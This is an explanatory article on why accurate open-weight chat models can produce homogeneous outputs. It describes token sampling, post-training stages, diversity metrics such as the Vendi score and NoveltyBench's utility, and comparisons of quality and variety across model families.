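# Variety and accuracy in open-weight chat models: why an accurate model can write dull text

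## What do variety and accuracy mean for a chat model?

A chat model is an AI system that answers requests in ordinary language. If it is open-weight, anyone can download its trained parameters (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and run it. People mostly compare chat models by accuracy, the share of outputs that are correct or acceptable. Variety, which most research papers call output diversity, is how much a model's outputs differ in substance when it answers the same request repeatedly. Accuracy is a suitable measure for requests with one right answer, but variety also matters for the many requests that have more than one good answer.

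A model can do well on accuracy and badly on variety. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that answers every request for a joke with a knock-knock joke. Each joke may be good, but a user who asks for five will probably be disappointed that they are all the same kind.

### How a model writes

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the software draws a special token that ends the answer.

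Suppose a user asks a chat model to write a metaphor about time. After the words "Time is a", the model might give "river" a probability of 0.5 and "thief" a probability of 0.2. One run may draw "river" and another "thief", and the rest of the answer depends on that draw because the model continues from it. The same model can therefore give different answers to the same request. Users can also change how tokens are drawn. Temperature flattens or sharpens the probabilities, and top-p discards unlikely tokens before the draw. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so it involves no random draw.

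A researcher who can see a model's probabilities can measure its habits directly. West and Potts (2025) did this with rock paper scissors in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*. Before each move, they added up the probabilities of all the tokens for each of "rock", "paper" and "scissors", and had an opponent program play whatever beat the most likely move. A model that puts 90% of its probability on rock loses to this opponent nine times in ten.

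### From base model to chat model

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The Allen Institute for AI trained its Olmo 3 models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in the main stage (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). The result is a base model, which continues the text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may answer it or add more questions, since documents contain both. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) points out that the goal of predicting the next token has little to do with whether the text is helpful, honest or safe.

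Post-training turns the base model into a chat model, usually in three stages:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers to example requests.
- Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers to the same request, one rated better than the other, and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common method.
- Reinforcement learning (RL) has the model write its own answers, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Often a program does the scoring, for instance by checking a sum or running a piece of code.

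Post-training recipes vary. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) covers an older form of RL in which people rate answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the chat model is trained to earn high predicted ratings. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds several steps to the list, such as rejection sampling, which keeps only the best of many sampled answers. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 that reasons before it answers, the developers used about 2.3 million examples in SFT, 200,000 pairs in DPO and 105,000 requests in RL.

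Every stage moves probability towards answers that a person, a program or another model has marked as good. Song warns that this can concentrate probability on a narrow set of preferred answers, which is called mode collapse.

### Why most of the evidence comes from open-weight models

To study variety properly, outside researchers need to change the sampling settings, and would like to see the token probabilities and the model as it was before each stage of post-training. Closed models allow little of this. According to Anthropic's migration guide, Claude Opus 5 returns an error if a developer sets temperature or top-p to anything but the default. In 2025 Microsoft listed temperature, top-p and token probabilities among the features that OpenAI's reasoning models did not support on its cloud service. Researchers can still collect and compare answers from closed models, but it is much harder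 for them to find out why the answers are so similar.

Open weights remove this restriction only for people who run the model themselves or use a host that allows other settings. NVIDIA describes Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, as an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot AI's own service fixes temperature at 1.0 and top-p at 0.95, according to its *kimi k3 quickstart*, and its *models overview* lists the same constraints for the newer K3.1 Pro. The version that NVIDIA hosts accepts any temperature from 0 to 1 but keeps top-p fixed, according to NVIDIA's *Request response from the model*. Someone with the weights and enough hardware can set both freely.

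Some developers also publish checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training. Ettinger and colleagues released every intermediate checkpoint of Olmo 3 along with the data, and they call such a release "fully open", unlike one that offers only the final weights. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, could therefore compare 13 Olmo 3 models, from the base model through each stage of post-training. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation between models, uses 21 public checkpoints from seven families, with one base model, one SFT model and one later model from each. But many open-weight releases lack some of these checkpoints. Qwen 3 32B, for example, has no public base model, so only its developer can measure how post-training changed it.

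This evidence is biased towards small models. Karouzos and colleagues worked at 7 billion parameters, and West and Potts at 8 and 70 billion. Few outsiders can run a model of Kimi K3's size, let alone obtain its checkpoints, so applying these results to the largest models requires some extrapolation.

### Accuracy, and a case where it is no help

Accuracy is easiest to define where a program can check the answer, but the score still depends on how many attempts a model gets. Karouzos and colleagues tested models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On a single attempt, the Olmo 3 base model was right 56% of the time and the finished reasoning model 93% of the time. When each model had sixteen attempts per problem and needed only one right answer, every model scored between 94% and 97%. The base model could therefore find the answer to nearly every problem, but much less reliably.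 No program can check stories and other open-ended work, so "correct" becomes "acceptable" and a judge has to decide. Karouzos and colleagues used another language model as the judge.

Now suppose that someone asks for a metaphor about time, first from a base model and then from the chat model that its developer made from it. The two models give these answers, with these probabilities:

| Answer | Base model | Chat model |
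|---|---|---|
| river | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| thief | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| weaver | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| tide | 0.10 | 0.02 |

All four metaphors are acceptable, so both models score 100% and accuracy can't distinguish them. Greedy decoding can't either, because both models would answer "river" every time. Random sampling does show a difference. In ten sampled answers, the base model produces 3.4 of the four metaphors on average and the chat model produces 1.8. The chance that all ten answers are "river" is about one in three for the chat model and about one in a thousand for the base model.

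The numbers in the table are invented, but real models behave similarly. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, a pickpocket in 16.4%, a weaver in 13.6% and a tide in 2.5%. Some answers contained more than one metaphor, so the shares overlap. In a separate set of answers from 43 open-weight models, a river appeared in 90.2%.

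Unlike the model in the toy case, a real base model sometimes ignores the request and writes something else. West and Potts threw away outputs that did not follow the instruction, and they ran their poetry test only on the 70-billion-parameter models, which were much better at producing a poem of the right length. Figures for base models often describe only the outputs that passed a filter like this.

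### Four things that people call variety

Whether two answers differ in substance depends on the request. Jain and colleagues ask whether a user would find the answers meaningfully different. Answers to "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" should all be the same, while "Name one Spanish-speaking country" has about twenty possible answers. A mathematics problem has one answer but may have several ways to solve it, and two stories can differ in plot, genre or setting. New wording alone does not count. On a story-writing task, Karouzos and colleagues found that the reasoning version of Olmo 3 used far more varied phrasing than the base model, but its stories were much more alike in meaning.

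Even with that settled, researchers use the word for four separate things.

The toy case concerns variety across repeated answers to one request. Researchers who report that a model has lost diversity usually mean this kind of variety, and they measure it by sampling many answers to the same request. Karouzos and colleagues sampled sixteen answers to each request.

Variety across requests means that answers to different requests differ from one another. A model that always compares time to a river, love to a garden and hope to a candle has a fair amount of variety across requests but none across repeated answers to the same request. A model could also have the opposite problem, offering several plots for any story but the same opening scene whatever the topic. Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier work by Kirk and others in which RL from human ratings reduced both kinds of variety.

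Variety across models matters to anyone who switches models hoping for a different answer. If one model always answers "river" and another always answers "thief", using both gives some variety even though each model repeats itself. Jiang and colleagues, in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), put open-ended requests to 25 models, 50 times each, and looked at the 50 most similar answers to each request. If every model had its own style and ideas, those 50 would all come from one model. On average they came from about eight. Schaeffer and colleagues dispute how much this proves, since answers to the same request resemble one another anyway.

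The last kind is variety within a single text, which can move in the opposite direction from variety across repeated answers. West and Potts asked versions of Llama 3.1 for a random whole number from 0 to 10. The base model's answers were fairly even, while Meta's own chat version answered "7" most of the time. When they asked for ten numbers at once, the lists from all the models looked more even. At 70 billion parameters, some chat models produced more even lists than the base model because they avoided repeats, which a truly random list would contain. These chat models would therefore seem to have plenty of variety if judged only by their lists, but little if asked for one number at a time.

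Variety and accuracy are easy to confuse in practice. In Schaeffer and colleagues' data, 132 of the 750 answers offered several metaphors instead of one, and 26 of the 37 things that the models compared time to appeared only in those answers. Counting those answers makes the models look more inventive than they would seem to a user who wanted a single metaphor.

### When less variety is an improvement

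A base model's variety includes its mistakes. Jain and colleagues use the question "How many divisors does 196 have?", whose answer is nine. Suppose a base model answers "nine" 60% of the time and otherwise says six, eight or ten, while the chat model answers "nine" 98% of the time. The chat model's answers vary much less, but only because it gives fewer wrong ones.

A fall in variety can mean that the model makes fewer errors, that it draws on fewer of the good answers, or both. Karouzos and colleagues separate these changes by measuring variety twice, once over all sixteen answers and once over only the correct ones. A fall that remains among the correct answers is real narrowing. How much of the fall remained depended heavily on the task. They could do this on only six of their fifteen tasks, because the method needs a program that can check which answers are correct. In the toy case,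 the whole fall is narrowing, since every answer was acceptable. No such check exists for real stories and poems, so it is harder to tell whether a chat model has dropped good ideas or weak ones.

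## How is variety measured?

In the toy case, the base model answers "river" half the time and the chat model nine times in ten. One way to measure this difference is the probability that two answers to the same request match. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) calls this the collision probability. It equals the sum of the squared probabilities of all the answers, which is 0.5² + 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.34 for the base model and 0.81 for the chat model.

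A model that chose evenly among K answers would have a collision probability of 1/K. Dividing 1 by a model's collision probability therefore gives its effective number of answers, which is the number of equally likely answers that would produce the same collision probability. Both models can produce four metaphors, but the base model has about 2.9 effective answers (1/0.34) and the chat model has about 1.2 (1/0.81).

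Skobelev and colleagues also divide a model's collision probability by that of a reference, usually a set of human answers, such as survey responses. A ratio of 2 then means the model offers half as many effective choices as people do. In the toy case, with the base model as the reference, the chat model's ratio is 2.4.

Other effective numbers differ in how much weight they give to rare answers. A common one is the exponential of the Shannon entropy, where the entropy is minus the sum of each probability times its natural logarithm. The simplest are a count of the possible answers, which gives rare and common answers equal weight, and 1 divided by the probability of the most common answer, which gives the other answers no weight.

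| Effective number | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain count of answers | 4 | 4 |
| From the entropy | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| From the collision probability | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| From the commonest answer only | 2.0 | 1.1 |

An effective number can mislead on its own. For the metaphors about time that Schaeffer and colleagues collected, the effective number (from the entropy) was 6.23 even though the river metaphor dominated, because some answers listed several metaphors. Among the 617 answers that settled on one metaphor, it was 1.86.

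To measure variety, researchers must first decide which answers count as the same. This is easy for one-word metaphors but hard for stories or explanations. Researchers compare longer answers by wording, meaning or substance.

### Comparing the wording

The oldest measures count word sequences. Researchers pool a model's answers, list every run of n consecutive words (an n-gram), and divide the number of different n-grams by the total. Guo, Shang and Clavel (2024), in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, average this ratio over runs of one, two and three words. A related measure, self-BLEU, scores how much each answer overlaps with the others, so a high self-BLEU means low variety.

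Longer texts repeat more of their n-grams, which lowers the ratio of different n-grams to total n-grams. Guo and colleagues therefore draw 40,000 n-grams at random from each model's output before counting. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) instead divides the number of different n-grams by the number expected if they were drawn at random from the vocabulary.

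Counting word sequences takes little compute and needs no second model, but it can score a less varied set of answers above a more varied one. "Time is a river" and "Time is a thief" contain six word pairs, four of them different, for a score of 0.67. "Time is a river" and "The years are a stream" contain seven word pairs, all different, for a perfect score of 1. The second set scores higher even though its two answers express the same idea and the answers in the first set express different ones.

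Researchers also use n-grams to measure how far a text departs from the model's training data. Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, call this originality and compute it from the share of n-grams that do not appear in that data. A model could score well on originality and still have no variety if it gave every user the same new metaphor.

### Comparing the meaning

Researchers compare meanings using a second model that turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings should get similar embeddings. The usual comparison is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 when they have nothing in common.

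The simplest summary is average pairwise similarity, which is the mean similarity over every pair of answers. Tevet and Berant (2020) pointed out in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* that reversing the sign of this average turns any measure of similarity between two sentences into a measure of variety. If similarity is 1 when two answers use the same metaphor and 0 when they use different ones, the expected similarity of two independent answers is the collision probability.

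One drawback is that the average flattens out as variety grows. With two equally common and wholly different answers, the average dissimilarity (1 minus the similarity) is 0.5 in a large sample. With four it is 0.75 and with eight it is 0.875, so each doubling of the variety adds less to the score. The Vendi score, from Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, avoids this because it is an effective number. It takes three steps to calculate:

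1. Put the similarity of every pair of answers into an n-by-n table, with 1 for each answer compared with itself, and divide every entry by n.
2. Find the table's eigenvalues, which add up to 1 and show how the spread divides among independent directions.
3. Treat the eigenvalues as if they were probabilities and take the exponential of their entropy.

The score is 1 if all n answers are identical and n if they have nothing in common. Two answers with a similarity of 0.8 score about 1.4. In the toy case, where similarity is again either 1 or 0, a sample with the same proportions as the table scores 3.4 for the base model and 1.5 for the chat model, matching the entropy row.

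The Vendi score also reflects how features are combined, which average similarity can miss. Suppose a model writes four stories using two plots, a heist and a ghost story, and two settings, Paris and a forest. A shared plot and a shared setting each add 0.5 to the similarity of two stories. In one batch, both heists happen in Paris and both ghost stories in the forest. In another, each plot appears once in each setting. The average similarity is the same for both batches, but the Vendi score is 2.0 for the first and 2.8 for the second.

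*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the measure to a family of scores with an adjustable order. The four rows of the table above correspond to orders zero, one, two and infinity. Low orders give more weight to rare items. The paper recommends orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity and order infinity for detecting duplicates.

All these scores depend on the embedding. *emb-diversity* (2026), which presents a software tool for such measurements, compared essays by people and by language models on the same topics. With an embedding trained on meaning, the Vendi scores were 89.0 for people and 83.8 for models. With an embedding trained on writing style, they were 3.3 and 1.57. The two embeddings have different scales, so scores can only be compared within the same embedding. Someone who used only the first would have concluded that the models were nearly as varied as people.

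### Comparing the substance

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) treats two answers as different only if a user who has seen one would likely benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot and different character names therefore count as one answer.

The benchmark has 1,100 prompts. The researchers wrote 100 themselves, covering random choices ("Roll a make-believe 20-sided die"), facts with many right answers, creative writing and matters of opinion. They took the other 1,000 from real conversations with ChatGPT, using GPT-4o to select requests that allow varied answers. Each model answers each prompt ten times at temperature 1. Eight of the researchers wrote their own answers to the 100 handwritten prompts as a human baseline. The researchers expect this baseline to understate human variety, since all eight worked or studied at the same institution.

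People could not sort every answer by hand, so the team labelled 1,100 pairs of answers as equivalent or not and trained a small classifier on 1,000 of them. On the other 100, the classifier agreed with the human labels 79% of the time according to the main text, but 71% according to an appendix. To sort a model's ten answers, a program uses the classifier to compare each in turn with one random member of every class found so far. An answer joins the class it matches, or starts a new class if it matches none.

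The first score, distinct-k, is the number of classes among k answers. Sixteen of the twenty models in the original test averaged fewer than four classes in ten answers. The score doesn't measure quality, so ten different nonsensical answers could score 10.

The second score, cumulative utility, adds quality. It assumes a user who reads answers one at a time and, after each, asks for another with probability p. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues call p the user's patience and set it at 0.8. An answer that repeats an earlier one is worth nothing. A new answer is worth its quality, on a scale from 1 to 10, which comes from a model trained to predict people's preferences. If v₁ is the worth of the first answer, v₂ that of the second and so on, then:

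utility = (1 − p) / (1 − p^k) × (v₁ + p × v₂ + p² × v₃ + … + p^(k−1) × v_k)

The fraction at the front keeps the score on the 1-to-10 scale. With three answers and a patience of 0.8, it is 0.2/0.488, or about 0.41. A model that gives the same answer of quality 10 three times scores 0.41 × 10 = 4.1. A model that gives three distinct answers of quality 5 scores higher, at 0.41 × (5 + 4 + 3.2) = 5.0. With ten answers, the model that repeats its quality-10 answer scores 2.2.

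The order of the answers also matters. A second idea gets a weight of 0.8 if it first appears in the second answer, but 0.13 if it first appears in the tenth. At a patience of zero, only the quality of the first answer counts, as in most benchmarks.

Classifier errors can add up when a program sorts many answers. Suppose a model gives one idea in ten wordings, and the classifier wrongly separates equivalent answers a fifth of the time, with each error independent. The model would get credit for about two distinct answers on average instead of one. This is only a rough estimate of the errors' effect, because real errors are probably not independent and the 79% figure does not show how they split between false matches and false differences.

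Later work has changed parts of the method. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) trains another classifier for tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and reports 89% accuracy on 200 held-out examples. *MemBubble* (2026), a benchmark of how an AI agent's memory affects its variety, has a model judge sort all the answers into classes at once instead of comparing pairs. It also reports the entropy of the classes, because the number of classes doesn't show how evenly the answers are spread among them. Ten answers that split 7-1-1-1 and ten that split 3-3-2-2 both form four classes, but their entropies are 1.4 and 2.0 bits.

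### Why the measures disagree

*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025) gives an example in which models had to write four sentences using the words walk, dog, take, park and couple. One set of sentences described different situations, including a couple who left the dog at home. The other mostly reworded one situation. A measure based on self-BLEU, adjusted so that higher means more varied, was higher for the reworded set (0.593 against 0.486). A Vendi score on embeddings was lower for that set (1.9 against 2.7). Across the paper's tests of 12 measures, those based on wording gave high scores even to sentences with their words shuffled at random.

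Embeddings have the same weakness in a milder form. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, studied correct solutions to mathematics problems, where variety means using different methods. They reworded solutions without changing the method, for instance by writing y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0. This put two solutions with the same method further apart than two with different methods, on both a word-pair measure and an embedding measure. Much of a solution's text, such as the restated problem, is also the same for every method, which hides real differences. Existing measures usually distinguished sets with one method from sets with two, but were much worse at distinguishing two from three.

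Measures built on the same embeddings can rank topics differently. Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers on twelve metaphor topics. Time was the least varied topic by the average similarity of each model's own answers, but it was the most varied and second most varied on two measures that count the directions in which answers spread. Most answers were close to "river", but the small differences between them pointed in many directions. Schaeffer and colleagues relied on average similarity because they wanted to know how tightly the answers cluster.

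*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that three embedding measures ranked its experimental conditions in nearly the same order, while a count of distinct word sequences did not always match. The agreement is some evidence that the choice of formula matters little, but measures that all depend on embeddings can share the same errors. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) mainly measures diversity by sorting ideas into categories. It uses embeddings only as a check, because they can confuse wording with meaning and the results depend on the embedding model and the cut-off.

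### How well the measures match human judgement

Tevet and Berant made the first systematic comparison of variety measures. They asked crowd workers to write five different responses to a prompt, then pick one and rephrase it five times. This produced some sets that varied in content and others that varied only in wording. For each measure, they then looked for the cut-off that best separated the two kinds of set. Guessing would classify a set correctly half the time.

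| Measure | Story endings | Replies to comments | Completions of a three-word opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| People rating the whole set | 95% | 81% | 89% |
| Sentence embeddings | 90% | 79% | 81% |
| Distinct word sequences | 77% | 67% | 68% |

People did best on all three tasks and word counts did worst. The test became standard, but Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, found that the workers' rephrased sets in one part of the data were often built on unusually dramatic endings, so the two kinds of set differ in more than their variety. Their own measure uses a base model to read the answers in sequence and score how hard the last one is to predict from the rest, with a penalty for incoherent text. Its best result on Tevet and Berant's larger dataset was 84.6%, against 89.7% for sentence embeddings.

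Model judges have done better in some newer tests. Jain and colleagues showed 11 people 105 pairs of GPT-4o answers and asked whether the two answers in each pair were meaningfully different. They then compared the majority view with several measures. The rank correlation with the majority view was 0.63 for vocabulary, 0.78 for embeddings and 0.60 for NoveltyBench's classifier. For three model judges, each told what kind of difference matters for the task, it was between 0.90 and 0.94. The correlation for NoveltyBench's classifier was only 0.13 on questions with several right answers, a type of prompt that comes from NoveltyBench itself, though there were just 15 such pairs.

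The judges' lead over embeddings shrinks on creative writing, where variety matters most to many users. The judges scored between 0.67 and 0.87 on this small sample, against 0.79 for embeddings, so a guided judge is not clearly better than an embedding. People also agreed with each other less often on creative writing (74%, against 90% overall).

Disagreement among people also limits how well anyone can validate a judge. In Lee and colleagues' study, two annotators labeled whether pairs of solutions used the same method, and they agreed on 64 of 80 pairs (80%). GPT-5.2 as judge matched the final labels 85% of the time and differed on only 2 of the 64 pairs where the annotators had agreed.

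Model judges also need careful handling, because the order of the options can bias them. When Zhang, Peng and Bollegala asked GPT-4o which of two sets was more varied, it chose the second 87% of the time, even though they had randomized the order. They then had it score each set separately five times and averaged the scores, which matched trained human annotators 80.6% of the time.

Quality also affects human ratings of variety. In Tevet and Berant's pilot tests, people gave low variety ratings to sets that were varied but badly written, so the final questionnaire had raters judge quality first and then told them to ignore it when rating variety. The same effect may be present in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), where three people rated each set of five stories. Relative to the other training methods, one method scored lower for variety with these raters than on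 the automatic measure. The suggested explanation is that raters are reluctant to call poor stories varied. Tevet and Berant also found that people struggle to rate more than ten answers at a time, so automatic measures are more practical for larger samples.

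## Do more accurate open-weight models vary less?

Some more accurate open-weight models do vary less, but this isn't a general rule. In the best-known comparison, small chat models gave more distinct answers than larger ones from the same family, and larger models are usually more accurate. Other tests of some of the same models found that variety fell little or not at all as quality rose. Much of the disagreement comes from how each test defines variety, and some comes from the prompts it uses.

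### Small and large models in NoveltyBench

Zhang and colleagues published NoveltyBench's results for 20 chat models in 2025. Newer models have since replaced these, but the results still clearly compare different sizes within a family. Eleven of the 20 have downloadable weights. The table shows the average number of distinct answers each gave in ten attempts and its cumulative utility, which also accounts for quality. "B" stands for billions of parameters.

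| Family | Model | Distinct answers in ten | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (Google) | 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| | 9B | 3.25 | 3.93 |
| | 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| | 3.2 3B | 5.10 | 3.24 |
| | 3.1 8B | 5.24 | 3.76 |
| | 3.3 70B | 2.49 | 2.87 |
| | 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Command R (Cohere) | R7B | 3.58 | 3.35 |
| | R | 2.68 | 2.98 |
| | R+ | 2.79 | 3.08 |

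In all three families the smallest model gave the most distinct answers, but variety did not fall steadily with size. In Gemma 2, almost the whole drop came between 2B and 9B, and tripling the size again made little difference. Llama 8B gave slightly more distinct answers than Llama 3B, and Llama 405B gave more than Llama 70B. Command R+, the largest model in its family, gave slightly more than Command R.

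The Llama models also come from three different releases, and Meta may have changed its post-training between them. The 8B and 405B models are both Llama 3.1, so comparing them is fairer. The number of distinct answers falls from 5.24 for the 8B model to 3.20 for the 405B model, a smaller drop than from the 8B model to the later 70B model.

The smallest Llama gave more distinct answers than any other model in the test but had the lowest utility in its family. Gemma 2 9B gave half as many and scored much higher on utility. Utility weights each new answer by its quality, so many of the small Llama's answers must have been poor. Some of its variety may come from errors, such as answering "Paris" to the NoveltyBench prompt that asks for a capital city in Africa.

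Poor answers can't explain all of the variety, however. Gemma 2 2B gave 5.66 distinct answers and had the highest utility of all 20 models. The best closed model, GPT-4o, had a utility of 3.27. But the model that scored quality was built on Gemma 2 27B, and it may give higher scores to answers written in Gemma's style, though Zhang and colleagues chose it because it did well on a standard test of such scorers.

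Which model size is best also depends on how many answers the user wants. The larger Gemma and Llama models did better when only the first answer counted, but they lost utility faster than the smaller ones as Zhang and colleagues assumed more patient users.

### Setting accuracy beside variety

NoveltyBench does not report accuracy, so the accuracy figures here come from Ettinger and colleagues, who tested the base models behind two of the chat models in the table. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the Gemma 2 9B base model scored 68.5% and the Llama 3.1 8B base model 56.4%. On a harder mathematics test they scored 32.9% and 19.2%, and on HumanEval, a coding test, they were almost equal (40.0% and 40.4%). In NoveltyBench, the Gemma chat model gave 3.25 distinct answers and the Llama chat model 5.24. The model that was better at mathematics therefore varied less, which is consistent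 with a trade-off. But this is only one pair of models, and accuracy was measured on the base models but variety on the chat models.

Two studies from 2026 measured quality and variety on the same tasks. *CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on eight tasks, including story writing, competition mathematics and coding with certain techniques forbidden. It scored each model from 0 to 1 on quality (for instance, whether the code works), novelty and diversity.

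In this study, the better models also tended to be more varied. DeepSeek V3, an open-weight model too large for most people to run, had the highest quality of all 17 models (0.749) and one of the highest diversity scores (0.728). Across the twelve open-weight models, the correlation between quality and diversity in the published scores is 0.77. Without DeepSeek V3 and its reasoning relative, DeepSeek R1, it drops to about 0.3, which is weak evidence with only ten models. Mistral 7B, for example, had the lowest quality of all but was more diverse than Llama 3.3 70B (0.607 against 0.534).

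Size had no consistent effect on diversity either. Diversity rose with size in Qwen 2.5 (0.445 at 7B, 0.605 at 32B and 0.632 at 72B) but fell in OLMo 2 (0.640 at 7B and 0.586 at 13B). The main results come from a single run of each task, so the smaller gaps could be noise.

The conflict with NoveltyBench is smaller than it looks, because much of the diversity score measures variety within a single text. In one task, the model lists ten nouns that are as unrelated as possible, and its score depends on how far apart their meanings are. A model that gave every user the same ten nouns could still score very well.

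*Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (Tan, Choy and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring repeated answers. The models solved problems one step at a time. At each step, a program sampled ten candidates, grouped those with the same meaning, and calculated the entropy of the groups. The program then added the model's most likely step to the solution. Model judges rated how well the finished solution fulfilled the task.

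All three studies include Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, so the results can be compared directly. The figures from Tan and colleagues are for practical problems that require unusual uses of everyday objects.

| Study | Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Distinct answers in ten | 5.24 | 2.49 |
| Hou and colleagues | Diversity (0 to 1) | 0.509 | 0.534 |
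| Tan and colleagues | Entropy of next steps | 2.13 | 2.10 |
| Hou and colleagues | Quality (0 to 1) | 0.313 | 0.401 |
| Tan and colleagues | Task fulfilment (0 to 1) | 0.27 | 0.39 |

The larger model is better than the smaller one on both measures of quality. It is half as varied on one measure of variety and about as varied on the other two.

Tan and colleagues found the same flat pattern across most of their models and concluded that task fulfilment grows with size but variety does not. The measure may explain part of the flatness. If they used natural logarithms, as is usual for this kind of entropy, the highest possible score for ten candidates is 2.30, reached only when all ten are different and equally likely. Every model scored between 1.96 and 2.19 on the practical problems, equivalent to roughly seven to nine equally likely ideas out of ten. With scores this close to the maximum,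 real differences between models could be hard to see.

The gaps were larger on their other two tasks, and the model with better task fulfilment varied more on one and less on the other. In story writing, Qwen3 32B (with its reasoning mode off) had higher entropy than Llama 3.1 8B (2.19 against 1.89) and far better task fulfilment (0.38 against 0.03). In proposing research ideas, Qwen3 again had better task fulfilment (0.51 against 0.29) but lower entropy (1.66 against 2.04). Across all the models and tasks, entropy and task fulfilment were only weakly correlated.

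Varied wording is also separate from uncertainty about the answer. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions on multiple-choice questions, where each model also explained its choice. When a model became less uncertain about the answer, the vocabulary in its explanations could become more or less varied, depending on the model and the measure. Every model's explanations also grew longer after tuning, and length alone affects many measures of wording. Guo and colleagues therefore keep vocabulary, sentence structure and meaning separate when they compare models' language with people's, rather than combining them in one score.

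### The request matters as much as the model

In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 18 open-weight models to find which gives the widest range of good answers. The models had between 0.6 and 72 billion parameters and came from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. The researchers asked each model to list as many valid answers as it could in one reply and kept collecting until they had 50. Their score, diversity coverage, is the total quality of the distinct answers divided by the total that 50 distinct answers of top quality would earn. Like utility in NoveltyBench, it penalises repetition and bad answers, but it ignores the order of the answers.

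A different model came first on each set of questions:

| Questions | Best model on average | Its coverage | A model picked at random for each question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple questions with a fixed list of answers | Llama 3.1 8B | 96.9% | 92.7% |
| NoveltyBench's handwritten prompts | Qwen3 14B | 47.0% | 37.5% |
| NoveltyBench's prompts from real users | OLMo 2 1B | 23.8% | 18.1% |

The result for real users' prompts resembles the one for the smallest Llama, except that here the tiny model won even after the score accounted for quality. On a held-out part of these prompts, this model, the best overall, gave 42.6 distinct answers out of 50 with an average quality of 3.0 out of 10, while a randomly chosen model gave 27.8 with an average quality of 3.7. A user who reads only one or two answers would probably still prefer a model with higher average quality.

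That advantage did not carry over to other requests. Liu and colleagues found that the model that did best on the real users' prompts had a coverage of 38.6% on the handwritten ones, barely above a random choice and well below Qwen3 14B.

Even within one set of prompts, the best model changed from prompt to prompt. Liu and colleagues called a model dominant on a prompt if it beat every other model by at least 5%. No model was dominant on 30% of the real users' prompts, and more than five models were each dominant on at least 5% of the prompts. Choosing the best model for every prompt in hindsight would have raised coverage from 23.8% to 33.0%. A ranking of models by average variety is therefore not much help in predicting which one will vary most on a particular prompt.

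### Models from 2025 and 2026

The widest comparison of quality and variety in newer models is NC-Bench's *Prose Variety* leaderboard, which scores 155 models. Prose variety is one part of NC-Bench's creative writing category, and each model also has an overall score. The table shows some of the open-weight models, and gives the version without reasoning where the leaderboard lists both.

| Model | Prose variety | Overall score |
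|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B (July 2025 version) | 81.4% | 80.1% |
| GLM 5.1 | 75.7% | 94.4% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 75.4% | 76.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.1% | 82.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.7% | 77.9% |
| GLM 4.5 | 69.0% | 86.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 68.2% | 92.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 62.1% | 86.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 54.0% | 86.1% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 51.0% | 86.4% |

GLM 4.5, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 9B and gpt-oss-120B have almost the same overall score, but their prose variety ranges from 51% to 69%. GLM 5.1 has the highest overall score in the table and the second-highest prose variety. Knowing the overall score of one of these models would not help much in predicting its prose variety.

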